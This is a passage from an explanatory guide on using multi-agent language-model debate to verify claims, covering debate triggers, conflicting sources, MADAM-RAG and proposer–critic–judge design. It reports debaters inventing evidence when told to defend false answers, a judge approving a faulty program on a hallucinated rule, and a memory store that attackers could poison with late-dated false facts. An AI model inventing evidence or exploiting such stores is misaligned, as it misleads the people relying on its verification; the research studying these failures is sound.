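**Stakes.** None of these signals measures how much an error would matter. Chang and Chang's *TRACE* specification allows a debate only when a hard flag, the stakes and the budget together justify one. A council might debate the causal claim if next year's fares depend on it, but not an equally uncertain claim about ticket design.

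### Why confident errors escape

Confidence, hesitation and disagreement all measure how settled an answer is, but a model with a firm misconception gives a settled answer that is wrong. It assigns the answer high token probabilities, criticizes it only weakly, and repeats it when asked again. A second model that learned from similar text may well agree.

Yoa and colleagues tested 2,000 answers to mathematics problems and found that 50.9% were right when the lowest token probability was below 0.50, compared with 85.5% when it was 0.99 or more. More confident answers were right more often, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong. With a threshold anywhere below 0.99, none of those errors would have been debated.

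Agreement between models has the same weakness. On MMLU, the two models in Liu and colleagues' system agreed on 80.1% of questions, and 92.2% of the agreed answers were right. The other agreed answers, about 6.3% of all questions, were wrong but never went to debate, and they account for almost half of the system's final errors.

MMLU was also the only set on which *iMAD* scored below full debate, at 89.2% against 89.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's many short, factual questions, where a wrong answer can be fluent and contain few signs of hesitation. The trigger started a debate that corrected the answer on 3.4% of questions, and skipped one that would have done so on another 3.5%.

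A stricter threshold would send more confident errors to debate, but debate might not correct them. On GSM8K, debate corrected 86% of the wrong answers that Fan and colleagues' trigger selected and would have corrected only 30% of those it passed over. When Liu and colleagues turned off early stopping, so that the process continued after the models agreed, token use on MMLU doubled and accuracy went from 86.30% to 86.36%. Confident errors need a different kind of check, such as a new source or a person who knows the subject.

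A verification pipeline should therefore never treat a skipped debate as a pass. The systems described here have to answer every question, so when they skip the debate, they accept the first answer. But a claim in the bus report that nobody has challenged is still as unverified as it was before.

A trigger based on agreement should compare the answers that instances gave before they communicated, because debate can lead them to agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) follows 1,963 questions on which the agents first disagreed. After three rounds, they had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%.

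### What debates cost

A gated system pays for a first answer to every question and for a debate on some of them. Fan and colleagues compared the total number of tokens per question, counting both what the models read and what they wrote:

| Method | MEDQA: right | MEDQA: tokens | GSM8K: right | GSM8K: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.6% | 653 | 71.3% | 618 |
| Vote among five samples | 77.3% | 3,482 | 74.5% | 3,622 |
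| Debate on every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 76.4% | 3,446 |
| DOWN, threshold 0.8 | 79.2% | 1,161 | 72.6% | 812 |
| *iMAD* | 82.0% | 1,300 | 84.8% | 1,025 |

On MEDQA, debating every question used about 64,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, compared with about 12,000 for *iMAD*. The number of extra tokens per additional right answer rises as the single model improves. On OKVQA, where the single model was already right 88.3% of the time, debating every question used about 390,000.

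The gate's benefits differed between the two datasets in the table. On MEDQA, debating the questions that *iMAD* held back would have corrected 4.8% of all answers and changed 4.9% from right to wrong, so the gate saved tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged. On GSM8K, debate would have corrected 2.9% and changed 11.3% from right to wrong, so the gate also improved accuracy.

Other studies found similar ratios. Parmar and colleagues found that debate took roughly four to seven times as many tokens as a single model. In Liu and colleagues' study, questions took an average of 980 tokens when the two models agreed and 5,695 when they settled the answer by debate.

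Comparisons of gated debate with full debate should also include a plain vote. Yoa and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems. Alone, it got 80.0% right with about 700 tokens per problem. Debate on every problem used 11,800 tokens per problem and lowered the score to 74.8%. A vote among seven separate answers reached 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and the gated system, which debates only selected problems, reached 87.2% with 1,100. Voting was therefore nearly as accurate as the gated system. If the comparison left out the vote, the gated system's whole gain in accuracy over full debate would seem to come from choosing when to debate.

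### Setting a threshold on held-out data

No published threshold will suit a new pipeline, because *r* and *d* depend on the models, the claims and the form of debate. The studies above suggest the following procedure, though none of them carries out all of it.

1. **Collect claims whose answers are now known.** They should resemble the claims that will reach the trigger. A council could use disputed or causal claims from old reports that a later audit settled. Divide them into a tuning set and a test set, and keep all the claims from one report on the same side.

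2. **Debate every claim in the tuning set, including the confident ones.** Record the trigger's score, the answer before debate, the answer after it, and the tokens used. Debates on confident claims are the only way to find out what a stricter threshold would do. Count ties and missing answers separately, since they are neither right nor wrong.

3. **Calculate *a*, *r* and *d* for each band of trigger scores.** Averages over the whole set can point the wrong way, as they do on GSM8K.

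4. **Decide how bad each kind of mistake is before looking at the results.** If overturning a right answer is *w* times as bad as missing a correction, break-even becomes *r* / (*r* + *w* × *d*). On MEDQA, setting *w* to 2 lowers it from 85.5% to 74.7%. The single model scored 76.6%, so debating every question would no longer be worthwhile. Counting only the damage is just as misleading. Li and colleagues calculated that cancelling all of 6,525 discussions would have saved 251 right answers and lost 804 corrections, which makes sense only if *w* is above 3.2. A verification pipeline may also want a heavier weight for a false claim that debate clears than for a true one that it blocks.

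5. **Compare several thresholds, along with "never debate" and "always debate".** Include a vote and a stronger model working alone. If several options score about equally well, take the one with the fewest debates. Eo and colleagues build this preference into a formula that gives credit for skipped debates and penalises a threshold whose accuracy falls below a statistical margin around the best result. The formula also penalises thresholds that skip debate on fewer than 10% or more than 90% of questions, but an extreme option can be the best one. When Li and colleagues tuned a rule for cancelling risky discussions on some models and applied it to others, it never cancelled one.

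6. **Fix the threshold and run the test set once.** Report corrections and spoiled answers separately, with a margin of error. The test set has to be larger than one might expect. At the rates Baba and Chudziak observed, it takes about 135 debates before the surplus of improvements is two standard errors above zero. If the trigger selects 14% of claims, that means nearly 1,000 claims with known answers. A council with 60 such claims can still choose a threshold, but should label it a guess.

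7. **Keep checking after launch.** Send a small random sample of the confident claims to a person, because the trigger will never select them. Repeat the measurements whenever the model or its settings change. Li and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one model, gpt-oss-20b, from low to medium. Among questions with a clear initial majority, the share of wrong answers that discussion corrected fell from 16.0% to 12.2%, and the share of right answers that it overturned fell from 3.1% to 2.2%.

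## What to do when the sources conflict

The exact checks on claim (c) found conflicting dates for the fare cut, 1 March in the council's press release and 1 April in the bus operator's annual report. Many conflicts have an easier remedy than a debate, and in some of them both sources are right.

### Four kinds of conflict

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) covers 458 questions, each with about nine web pages from a search. Annotators with linguistic training labeled how the pages related to one another. The pages agreed on 161 questions. On 115 they gave different but compatible answers, on another 115 they reflected conflicting opinions or research findings, and on 62 the conflict came from outdated pages. Only 5 questions involved misinformation. The questions came from collections known to produce conflicts, so these shares don't describe web searches in general.

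The labels correspond to four situations that call for different treatment:

| Kind of conflict | What to check before a debate | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| One source is outdated | When each source appeared, and whether the fact can change | The current answer |
| One source is wrong | Where each source got its information, and the original record | The answer from the reliable source |
| The question is ambiguous | The full passages, to see whether they describe different things | Each answer, with the meaning it fits |
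| Experts disagree | Whether each expert really holds the position | Both positions, with the evidence for each |

Quotation matching comes first because the sources may not actually conflict. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", the short extracts on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a car. A pipeline should find the exact sentence in each source and have one model read the text around it. If the "1 April" in the annual report is the start of a student discount, the sources don't conflict.

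Publication dates settle a conflict only when the fact changes over time. For example, the newest page is usually the best guide to the number of known planets outside the solar system. But the date of a fare cut doesn't change, so the annual report isn't more reliable just because it's newer. It might give the correct date for a cut that happened a month later than planned, or its author might have confused the cut with the start of the financial year.

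Knowing a statement's provenance, or where it came from, helps to find a plain error. In one example from the study, a page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of a television season. Another page listed 4 April as the premiere and 30 May as the final episode, which suggests that the first page mistook the date of the final episode for the release date. The pipeline doesn't need a debate if it can find the broadcaster's schedule. For claim (c), the equivalent is the operator's ticket sales, where a program can look up the first day passengers paid the lower fare.

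Two answers can both be right if they don't contradict each other. The question "Who has the biggest airport?" has one answer by land area and another by number of passengers, and a good response gives both without presenting them as conflicting. The two dates for claim (c) would also be compatible if the documents refer to different events.

Disagreement between experts also calls for two answers, although they can't both be true. Two economists who compare the city with different neighbours might reach opposite conclusions about claim (d). A debate could show why they differ. A judge who has to name a winner would hide the disagreement, which is what the council most needs to know about.

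Models are only moderately good at identifying which kind of conflict is present. The best of five models tested in 2025 chose the annotators' label 65.3% of the time. Giving the models the correct label raised the share of responses that treated the conflict appropriately by 24 percentage points on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, gave a neutral summary of conflicting opinions only 36% of the time without help, and 73% when it first had to name the type of conflict.

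### Why counting sources misleads

Suppose a further search on claim (c) finds a local newspaper and a travel website that both give the date as 1 March. The newspaper printed the council's press release almost word for word, and the website copied its date from the same release. All three documents originate from the council's press office, so they count as one source, and the count is still one to one rather than three to one.

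*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test for this. It instructs a model to trace each cited source to its "evidence root", the origin of its support for the claim, and to group the sources by root. An answer passes only if its sources have at least two distinct roots. A report that cited all three documents as support for 1 March would fail.

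Copying is often only partial. The newspaper's reporter may have used the press release but also asked a driver when the price changed. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for such cases. If the errors of *k* sources follow a normal distribution and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the sources together are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Three sources are worth three when *ρ* is 0 and only one when *ρ* is 1. For questions with two possible answers, they calculated exact values for the case in which any single report is right 65% of the time.

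If one of the two dates is right, both were equally likely at the start, and the annual report is independent of the other three documents, then each independent report multiplies the odds of its date by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

| Correlation among the three reports of 1 March | Independent reports they are worth | Probability of 1 March, with one report against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 78% |
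| 0.3 | 1.70 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 54% |
| 1 (plain copies) | 1.00 | 50% |

The 65% is an assumption, since nobody knows a press office's reliability this precisely. The table still shows how much can depend on one fact that is left out of a simple count of sources. If the newspaper and the website are plain copies, finding them should not change anyone's mind about the date.

Telling the model to count each source once can overcorrect. Shao and colleagues gave four models that instruction and artificial reports for which they could calculate the correct probabilities. When the reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were independent and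 better when the reports were copies. It is safer for the pipeline to merge outright copies before any model reads them and to keep partly independent reports, with a note on what they share.

Long runs of identical words, shared misprints and phrases such as "according to the council" are good signs of copying, while general similarity is a weaker one. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a debate system that rejects any new passage whose meaning is too close to one it already holds. This keeps repetition out of the debate, but it could also discard independent confirmation, because two researchers who separately find the same result will write similar passages.

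Models are also easily swayed by repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places. The models generally preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference. Nothing in the material settled which version was right, yet most of the models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already found plausible. A wrong date of 1 April might be such an error, because many financial years start then.

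### MADAM-RAG, with one agent for each document

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found. The usual method puts all the documents into one prompt. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, introduced MADAM-RAG, which separates the documents and then holds a discussion about them:

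1. Each document goes to its own agent, and all the agents are instances of one model. An agent sees the question and its own document, and gives an answer with an explanation.
2. An aggregator, another instance of the model, reads all the answers. It writes a combined answer, which may list several valid ones, and explains what it accepted and rejected.
3. Each agent receives the aggregator's answer and explanation, and either keeps its own answer or revises it.
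4. The aggregator reads the new answers. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds, and the aggregator's last answer is final.

In the paper's example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. A third, altered document gives 1998 for the basketball player, and a fourth has no birth date. The aggregator should return 1963 and 1956, each with the right person, and drop 1998. This process is closer to group discussion than to judged debate, because no agent is assigned to oppose another.

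Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions. Each FaithEval question has one right answer and documents that contradict one another. Each AmbigDocs question uses a name shared by different people or things, so a response has to include every valid answer. Their own set, RAMDocs, combines both problems and adds irrelevant documents. Its 500 questions average 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents each. A response counts as right only if it contains all the valid answers and none of the false ones.

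| Model | FaithEval: one prompt → MADAM-RAG | AmbigDocs: one prompt → MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs: one prompt → MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

MADAM-RAG scored higher in every comparison. But on RAMDocs, the most realistic set, the gain was 1.8 to 5.8 points, and about two thirds or more of the responses were still wrong. With five or six documents and three rounds, it also makes up to about 20 model calls, while the usual method makes one.

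Much of the gain seems to come from reading the documents separately. With Llama on FaithEval, MADAM-RAG scored 37.8% after the first round, before any agent had seen the others' answers. By then it had two thirds of its final advantage over the single prompt, and the later rounds added 5.3 points.

Tests of related designs mostly agree. *To Isolate or to Score?* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested smaller models on documents that contradicted one another. Llama 3.1 8B got 13.9% right when it read the documents together, 50.6% when it answered from randomly chosen documents one at a time and took the most common answer, and 50.2% when three agents first scored the documents. Mistral 7B did benefit from the scoring, which raised its result from 24.5% to 43.5%, while Qwen3 8B already did well with the documents together and gained nothing from separation. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document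 Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) found that one relevance score per document improved accuracy, and that further judgements and specialist roles added no reliable benefit. Neither study tested MADAM-RAG itself. Anyone planning to use it should first try the version with one round and one aggregator.

When Wang and colleagues took questions with two valid answers, each in one document, and added one to three false documents, accuracy fell steeply. It dropped by 46% for both of the methods they compared with MADAM-RAG, whose own accuracy also fell but stayed higher. MADAM-RAG did better when one valid answer simply had more supporting documents than the other. Its aggregator increased the share of listed answers that were right, but the system also left out slightly more valid ones.

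If each document is assigned its own agent, copies of the same document get separate agents. On claim (c), three agents would argue for 1 March and one for 1 April, so the aggregator would receive the same misleading three-to-one split. Assigning one agent to each evidence root would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues did not test that version.

Splitting documents between agents also depends on each agent extracting the right answer from ordinary prose. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents and uses exact rules to group the extracted answers. The adapted method did better than single prompts on documents written to a template, but worse on more natural text.

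### Starting a debate when the evidence disagrees

MADAM-RAG runs a discussion for every question. Two other systems run one only when they measure a conflict in the evidence. The triggers described earlier rely instead on a model's confidence.

**Health claims.** Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, built a two-stage system. A model finds ten articles about a claim and records three things for each one:

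- whether it is relevant (0 or 1);
- how many of six features of a scientific paper it has, such as an experimental setup and stated limitations, which gives a weight from 0 to 6;
- whether it supports the claim (+1) or refutes it (−1).

The agreement score is the weighted average over the relevant articles, with each supporting article counted as +1 and each refuting article as −1. The system accepts the claim if the score is 0.7 or above, rejects it if the score is −0.7 or below, and otherwise starts a debate. For example, if ten articles have equal weight and nine support the claim, the score is 0.8 and the system accepts it. If only eight support it, the score is 0.6 and a debate starts. In the debate, one agent argues from the supporting articles and another from the refuting ones. After each round, a judge either rules or asks for another round, up to a total of five.

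The test used GPT-4o and three sets of health claims.

| Set | Claims | Settled without debate | Macro-F1, first stage only | Macro-F1, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Health | 113 | 50.1% | 0.783 | 0.814 |
| HealthFC | 327 | 58.1% | 0.743 | 0.824 |
| SciFact | 188 | 64.9% | 0.855 | 0.831 |

Debate improved results on two sets and worsened them on the third, where the first stage was already strongest. Chen and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each method, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of debate from that of the extra reading, so a single model that read the same extracts once might have done as well.

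Some of the harm may come from the system giving both sides the same number of articles. A claim with eight articles for it and two against reaches the judge as two against two, which is fair to the debaters but hides the balance of evidence. The agreement score has the opposite fault, because it counts ten news stories about one clinical trial as ten pieces of evidence. Grouping the articles by trial before calculating the score would address this.

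*A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (Ahadian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which visible joint damage and the patient's pain often don't match. A statistical model predicts a patient's pain from the damage, and the discordance score is the actual pain minus the predicted pain. One agent interprets the damage and another interprets the pain. If the discordance score passes a threshold or the two agents' readings conflict, they hold a short debate in which both must cite the numbers. A third agent, the lead consultant, then decides using rules fixed in advance.

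Clinicians who didn't know which version had produced a report judged whether it was acceptable:

| Version | Approval rate | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| Two specialists and a consultant, no debate | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| The same, with debate when readings conflict | 0.88 | 4.4 |
| Debate with the trigger signal removed or randomised | 0.82 | 4.0 |

The last row is a useful control that most studies of triggers lack. Debates at the wrong moments did slightly worse than no debates, which suggests that the timing mattered more than the extra dialogue. But Ahadian and colleagues call the results preliminary, with the full set of blinded ratings still to come. Approval measures whether a report seems sound to a clinician, which is weak evidence that the report interprets the disease correctly.

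Unlike the two dates in claim (c), the two readings are both true. The knee is badly damaged but hurts very little, and that mismatch helps to classify the patient. The debate should explain how the findings fit together, because a rule that made one specialist the winner would lose information.

### Showing the contradiction to the debaters

When a conflict goes to debate, the designer has to choose what the debaters see. Many systems store facts in a shared memory that removes contradictions by ranking the competing versions, often by date, and passing on only the top one. In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good approach.

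In one experiment, researchers turned long recorded conversations into a store of short facts and planted a false version of 122 facts. They dated each false version 30 days after the true one, so a rule that preferred the newest version would choose the false one. Three agents then debated questions about the conversations for two rounds, and a judge gave the answer. In one condition, the debaters saw only the top-ranked version of a disputed fact. In the other, they saw all the versions, with the writer, trust score and amount of support for each. Both conditions used the same debate procedure and almost the same number of tokens.

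Showing all the versions raised the F1 score from 0.116 to 0.456. (F1 here measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, so it isn't comparable with the macro-F1 used for the health claims.) The system adopted 7 of the 122 planted falsehoods, down from 22.

These figures come from a second run. In the first, the store passed on at most 40 facts per question, a limit that Khan and colleagues had declared in advance. The gain was only 0.043 over all questions and 0.084 on those with a planted falsehood, and the fall in adopted falsehoods, from 5 to 3 of 51, could easily be chance. They then found that the search had retrieved the contradiction for only 12 of the 51 questions, so for the rest there was usually no contradiction to show. Raising the limit to 200 increased this to 40 of 51 and produced the larger effect. The explanation is convincing, but the headline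 result depends on a setting they changed after the first results.

A replication on Wikipedia passages found a weaker effect. F1 rose by 0.111 on the 33 of 100 questions where the search had found a conflict, but the gain over all 100 was only 0.032, which was within the margin of error. The number of adopted falsehoods fell from 3 to 2 out of 67. All the runs used one model, gpt-oss-120b.

Putting the whole conversation in the prompt was still more accurate than any form of retrieval, by 0.05 to 0.21 in F1, but it used about 13 times as many tokens. This was possible only because every conversation fitted in the model's context window. The four documents on claim (c) would probably fit too, so the council has little reason to select extracts. The experiment also doesn't show that debate is the best way to use a visible contradiction, because both conditions included a debate. A single model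 that saw all the versions might have caught many of the same falsehoods.

The result is a reason not to let a simple rule choose between the sources in advance. A store that always picks the newest version would give the debaters 1 April from the annual report, and they would never learn about the press release. Anyone able to write to the store could also exploit this rule by giving their entry a late date. Khan and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked new facts if they fitted poorly with the stored ones. It stopped at most 3 of the 122 falsehoods, because the falsehoods used names already in the store. With the higher limit, the filter lowered F1 by 0.075, mainly by marking true facts as out of date.

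For claim (c), the debaters should therefore receive both dates, with the exact sentences that state them, the publication dates and a note that the newspaper and the website copied the press release. They should also be able to ask for more evidence. In PROClaim, both sides search for new evidence between rounds. When Chowdhury and colleagues turned this search off, accuracy on claims about COVID-19 fell by 7.5 points, from 81.7%, while agreement among the three judges rose. A request for the March ticket sales would do more to settle the date than a long argument about whether a press office or an annual report is more trustworthy.

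## Running the exchange between proposer, critic and judge

In each debate, the proposer commits to a claim, the critic assesses it, both make speeches, the judge tests the points they dispute, and the pipeline records a verdict. This order combines parts of several published designs. Nobody has tested the combination, but there is evidence for most of the individual choices.

### Fixing the claim

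The proposer should commit to one sentence, such as "the fare cut caused most of the rise", before the critic sees it, and neither side should be able to change it during the debate. Otherwise the proposer can retreat to "caused some of it" as soon as the critic points to the college as another cause, and the judge may not notice the change. A weaker version is a new claim and should get its own debate.

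Ambiguous tasks affected the results when Elasky and colleagues tested debate on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. In their early experiments, judges who read a debate approved 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the program. The researchers traced the difference to faults in the tasks. Their review flagged problems in 646 of them, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. One task included both end points in a range of dates, so 1 to 10 January should count as ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them even though they failed the test.

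If anyone will rely on the reasoning, the claim should also include it. In a pilot debate on a mathematics problem, the proposer's final number was right, and the critic approved it without checking the step it depended on.

In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), the proposer supports its answer with three to five smaller claims that a verifier can check separately. For the fare cut, the claims might be that the rise began after the cut, that it also appeared on routes far from the college, and that a similar city with unchanged fares had no such rise. A critic can then dispute one claim without disputing everything at once.

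### The critic's first assessment

The critic reads the claim and the evidence and records whether it agrees before the proposer defends the claim. In Elasky and colleagues' procedure, the critic sees the proposer's answer at this point but no speeches, and it can't switch sides later. Assessing the claim early gives the critic some protection against adopting the proposer's framing of the problem. A review of the transcripts found that in 85 to 100% of the cases where critics approved a wrong answer, they had accepted the proposer's rule or breakdown of the problem and checked the answer against that. Hearing a persuasive speech first would probably make this worse.

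The designer must also decide whether the critic may agree with the proposer. Many experiments assign the two sides opposite answers, so one of them has to defend a falsehood. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with two others for finding mistakes in GPT-4's answers. In one alternative, the debaters revised their views towards agreement. In the other, called ColMAD, they worked together, with each supplying evidence its partner had missed and conceding points that were right. The table gives F2 scores averaged over ten runs. F2 is like F1 but penalises a missed error more than a false alarm.

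| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Assigned sides | Seeking agreement | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Debaters with assigned sides did much worse than one model alone in every row. Their transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims, as expected when a debater is told to win with a bad case. ColMAD avoided this damage, but it beat the better single model by at most 2.6 points, and it fell 1.5 points short when GPT-4o mini was paired with the weaker Mistral.

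Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that collaboration is at least as good as competition. Their experiment is better evidence than the proof, because they define the comparison in collaboration's favor, assessing competitive debate by its worst stable outcome and collaborative debate by its best.

Assigning positions to debaters can also give one side an advantage unrelated to the evidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their beliefs. This favours the truth only if those beliefs are right.

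A critic that is free to agree, unlike one ordered to object, can also correct a judge that is too strict. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, often rejected right answers when it read them without a critic. Adding the critic's assessment raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 percentage points. If the critic agrees with the claim about the fare cut, however, the record should state that nobody has argued the other side.

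### Speeches, order and quotations

In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the speech the first has just made. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and see only the speeches from earlier rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the simultaneous form because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker. Each side gets three turns of at most 100 words.

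Other evidence suggests the opposite, that the first speaker has the advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers had not introduced a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%. *When Order Matters* (2026) found a similar advantage for the first speaker in group discussions. A strong model had less influence if it spoke after two weaker ones, and the group's final accuracy was lower.

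Since the advantage can go either way, no fixed correction will remove it. Simultaneous speeches help because neither speech in a round answers the other, so the pipeline can show them to the judge in either order. It should get one ruling for each order and record "undecided" if the rulings differ. This requires a second call to the judge, which is worthwhile because an order effect of 20 to 40 points is larger than nearly every benefit of debate reported so far.

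Whether debaters argue simultaneously or sequentially also affects some models more than others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that GPT-4o argued much more persuasively in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash in sequential ones, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well in both. Replacing one debater with another model may therefore change which side the judge finds convincing.

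Before the judge reads the speeches, a program should check every quotation against its source. ColMAD's check requires an exact match, and its debaters are also asked to list ways their own claims might fail. One of Elasky and colleagues' debates shows why the check should be automatic. The critic had solved a grid puzzle correctly but misread the proposer's grid, and objected to a 7 in a cell that contained a 6. The critic repeated its objection even after the proposer quoted the row correctly. A string comparison would have ended the dispute.

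Debaters can also invent evidence other than quotations, such as the steps a program takes. On programming problems, 3.0 to 10.7% of the critics' assessments rejected a correct program, usually because the critic had traced its steps wrongly. On grid puzzles, where each rule must fit several worked examples, the rate of such rejections was only 0.8 to 1.7%. If the debaters disagree about a program's output or the total of a column of passenger counts, the pipeline should run the program or add up the column and give both sides the result.

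### What the judge does with a criticism

The judge's task is to check the disputed points, not to decide who argued better. Elasky and colleagues' main experiment shows how much this difference matters. It used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A stronger model wrote and defended each answer, another instance of the same model acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

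The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in hundredths. The next column gives the wrong answers the judge accepted, as a share of all answers. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct rulings in which it did some checking itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
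| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairings, mainly because their judges accepted fewer wrong answers. False rejections changed by less than three points. In a verification pipeline, reducing false acceptances is more important than reducing false rejections.

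The last two changes in macro-F1 are too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three points for gpt-oss and five for the smaller Qwen pair.

Two transcripts show the difference in the judges' behaviour. In the first, the problem was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the supplied examples and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

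In the second, the critic told the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when the input was zero. The program did fail on zero, although the critic misstated what it would print. The judge replied with a table in which the program had a special rule for zero. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 0.99.

### The critic's advantage

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two things are true:

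- The critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is between the critic's macro-F1 and the macro-F1 of the judge when it reads the answer alone, without speeches.
- The judge treats the criticism as a claim to check, and does not merely summarise it as testimony.

Both conditions held for the three pairings that improved, and neither held for the other two. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pair scored only 0.7 points above its judge. In both pairings, the judge also checked less once a critic was present, as if the critic's opinion had made it unnecessary.

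Checking whether a debater model is better at assessing answers than at producing them doesn't show whether debate will help. All five debater models were better at assessing, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing. A critic has to know something that the judge doesn't, and being better at criticism than at problem-solving doesn't ensure this.

Adding a critic has a different effect from adding more text. Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer. Macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 for the smaller one.

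However, the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair came partly from judge instructions that lowered the score for consultancy, the setup without a critic. The judge was instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own counterexample. Without a critic, it sometimes invented a fault and rejected a good program. With simpler instructions, consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and debate only from 0.833 to 0.847, so the gain fell to 7.3 points. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model started returning verdicts that the software couldn't read. A designer therefore has to test the instructions on the model that will use them.

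A stronger judge reduces the gain from debate further. When Elasky and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, consultancy scored 0.805 and debate 0.837. With simpler instructions, the scores were 0.820 and 0.839, a difference that could be due to chance. A council that can use its best model as the judge may get most of the benefit without a debate.

A pipeline could also use the critic's assessment directly. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's assessment ended within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so they added little accuracy. Researchers in scalable oversight keep a weaker judge because people may trust it when they don't trust the stronger model. Where that concern doesn't apply, comparisons should include the critic working alone.

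Elasky and colleagues warn that the condition is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They also derived it from the same results it explains. Both parts of the condition failed in both unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check, or whether a careful judge would benefit from a poor critic. The figures on checking come from a model's review of the transcripts, and no human review has confirmed them.

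### Why one criticism is usually enough

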